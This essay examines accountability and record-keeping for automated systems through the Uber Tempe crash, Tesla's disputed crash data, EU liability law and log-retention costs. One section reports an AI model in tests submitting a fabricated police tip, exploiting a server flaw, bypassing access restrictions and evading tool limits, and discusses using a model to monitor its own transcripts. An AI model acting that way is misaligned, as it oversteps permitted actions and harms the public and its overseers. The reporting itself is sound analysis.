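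Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test, and Uber soon settled with members of Herzberg's family. In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The NTSB adopted its report eight months later. In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

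The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of someone like Vasquez a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Investigators initially put much of the blame on the control room staff, but a light on the control panel had misled the staff. It showed only that a valve had received the command to close, when the valve was stuck open.

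Tempe fits this description only in part. Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and probably enough time to stop, but she was watching television, whereas the staff at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with a misleading instrument. But the NTSB describes Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and had removed the colleague and the emergency braking that might have made up for her mistakes. Her fault doesn't excuse the company, but it would be a misuse of Elish's idea to excuse the nearest person whenever an organisation also failed.

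The records may help explain why only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The vehicle recorded her actions to a hundredth of a second, and a camera filmed her face. NTSB's report attributes to the company the decisions to suppress braking, disable Volvo's system and remove the second employee, but doesn't name the people who approved them. This is understandable in a report that avoids blame, but a prosecutor needs to show what a particular person did and knew. If Uber had recorded who approved each decision, when and why, investigators could have questioned those people. That record might also have cleared them, for instance by showing that they had good evidence that one overseer was enough.

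### The dispute over Tesla's crash data

A Florida case over a 2019 crash ended differently. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, which could steer and control speed but required the driver to stay attentive. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he drove through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while looking for a phone he had dropped. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it, killing her and injuring him.

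McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. They also sued Tesla, arguing that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did not adequately warn them of its limits. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault and that the car was not defective. It pointed out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control.

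In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) says the verdict departed from earlier cases, in which Tesla had successfully put all the blame on drivers. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

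In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver mainly responsible. That does not follow, since a company with a third of the responsibility could still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, which is a better argument if true. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending as of the latest court papers, from summer 2026.

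The crash data became a separate dispute. Electrek (2025), which is strongly critical of Tesla, reports from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" with video and vehicle data to Tesla's servers within about three minutes, received a confirmation, and then deleted its own copy. When the Benavides family and Angulo asked for the data years later, Tesla said it didn't have it. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the plaintiffs hired a hacker to examine a chip from the car, and that Tesla later said in court that it did have the data.

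The hacker took only minutes to find the data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025). Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that deleting the car's copy was routine, so the deletion alone does not show bad faith. But the routine left Tesla with the only readily accessible copy of evidence about its own liability. If the car had also sent a fingerprint of the snapshot to an independent body, nobody would have needed a hacker to prove that the snapshot existed.

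It is hard to tell from these two cases whether better records lead to fairer results, because the legal rules differed. Vasquez faced a criminal charge, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the jury in the Florida civil case could divide responsibility by percentage. Dividing responsibility suits accidents of this kind, in which both a person and a company have usually made mistakes.

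### The police tip that nobody noticed

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was doing example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of a test. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

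The police then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. Anthropic and the police had each held a record of it for more than two months without knowing. By luck, a spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time or directing suspicion at an innocent person.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because the company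 did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

It is fairly clear that Anthropic must answer for the tip. It built the model, designed the test and ran it on live websites, and no overseer approved the submission. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. It could have done so in July, but nobody had read the log that showed this was needed.

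Reading the logs is a large task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage of this search flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

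People could not have done this alone. At one minute per transcript, reading all 481 million would take about 8 million hours, a year's work for more than 4,000 people. Even the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would take about 153,000 hours. But when Claude is used to look for Claude's misbehaviour, the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it reviews. People should therefore check a sample of the transcripts it clears.

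A search also tends to find only what its designers had in mind. Anthropic published the results on 9 September and discovered the police tip 19 days later. It regards the tip and similar actions as much less serious than the break-ins, so a search for incidents comparable to the break-ins might have missed the tip even if the transcript was included.

The fleet's companies would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If one journey in 10,000 includes a near miss that nobody reports, a reviewer who watches 100 random journeys a week can expect to find one about every two years. Searching for journeys with sudden braking, stop commands or very close passes would be more productive. The random sample would still be worthwhile, because a vehicle that never detected the cyclist would not brake for her.

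### The EU's new liability rules

The cyclist could sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is meant to correct this imbalance. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was not careless, and the directive makes clear that software counts as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, which apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so two vehicles in the same fleet could come under different laws.

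Under the new rules, the cyclist must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps because a raw log might contain millions of lines of code numbers.

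If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the vehicle was defective, and the manufacturer bears the burden of disproving it. The cyclist must still show that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, though the court can presume the causal link if the injury is typical of the defect. The court can also presume a defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely.

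Missing logs can count against the manufacturer in another way. A court must presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's introductory text gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. So, at least where the law requires logs, a manufacturer cannot improve its position by building a vehicle that records nothing.

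Deleted logs are harder to deal with. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer still has. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but an injured person usually has three years to sue. A company could therefore delete its logs after six months and truthfully tell the court that it has nothing to disclose. Whether a judge could count the deletion against the company may depend on national law. The simplest solution would be a law requiring companies to preserve all relevant logs as soon as they learn of an injury. Until such a law exists, the cyclist's lawyer should write to the company within days of the accident and ask it to preserve the logs.

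The rules would also not settle a dispute like the one over Tesla's data. If a manufacturer insists that it has no snapshot, the court needs some reason to believe one exists before it can penalise the company for withholding it.

The directive also normally leaves out operators such as the grocery chain, because it applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. Yet the grocery chain's control room holds the log of what the overseer saw and did. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order operators of high-risk systems to disclose evidence too, but withdrew it in 2025. The cyclist would therefore have to rely on national rules to get the log. With only the manufacturer's evidence, she might never find out that the grocery chain had assigned ten vehicles to one overseer.

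### The costs of keeping logs

Storage is the smaller cost. Suppose each of the 12 vehicles works 16 hours a day. Text entries at 10 kilobytes a second per vehicle would add up to about 7 gigabytes a day for the fleet, or 1.3 terabytes in six months. Video from four cameras, at 2 megabytes a second per vehicle, would take 200 times as much, about 250 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, the companies would pay about $25 a month to store six months of text and $5,000 a month to store the video. They could probably afford this for 12 vehicles, but with thousands they would have a strong incentive to keep less.

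The harm to privacy is more serious. The vehicles film children outside schools, people entering clinics and customers at their front doors. Six months of footage could show a neighbour's daily routine. The control-room log also records the overseer's work minute by minute, and a manager could use it to discipline her for taking breaks. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it.

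The companies can reduce the problem by treating text and video differently. They could keep the text for three years, to match the usual time limit for a claim. They could overwrite video after 30 days, unless a collision, sudden braking, a stop command or a complaint from the public triggers the system to save the two minutes before and after. Thirty days of video would take about 41 terabytes. A shorter period, such as 48 hours, would protect privacy better, but an injured cyclist may be in hospital for longer than that before she can complain.

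If the chain includes only each video's fingerprint, the companies can delete a video and still verify the rest of the log. They can also prove that any clip they kept is the original.

Who can see the recordings matters as much as how long they are kept. Uber's cabin cameras intruded on its overseers' privacy but did little to protect pedestrians, because supervisors rarely watched the videos. After the crash, Uber installed a system that immediately warned any overseer who looked away from the road for several seconds, and also sent a report to a supervisor. This system is more intrusive, but it might have made Vasquez look up in time. The fleet's companies could limit the intrusion by letting supervisors see only flagged clips, banning the use of footage to enforce punctuality, and logging everyone who opens a video.
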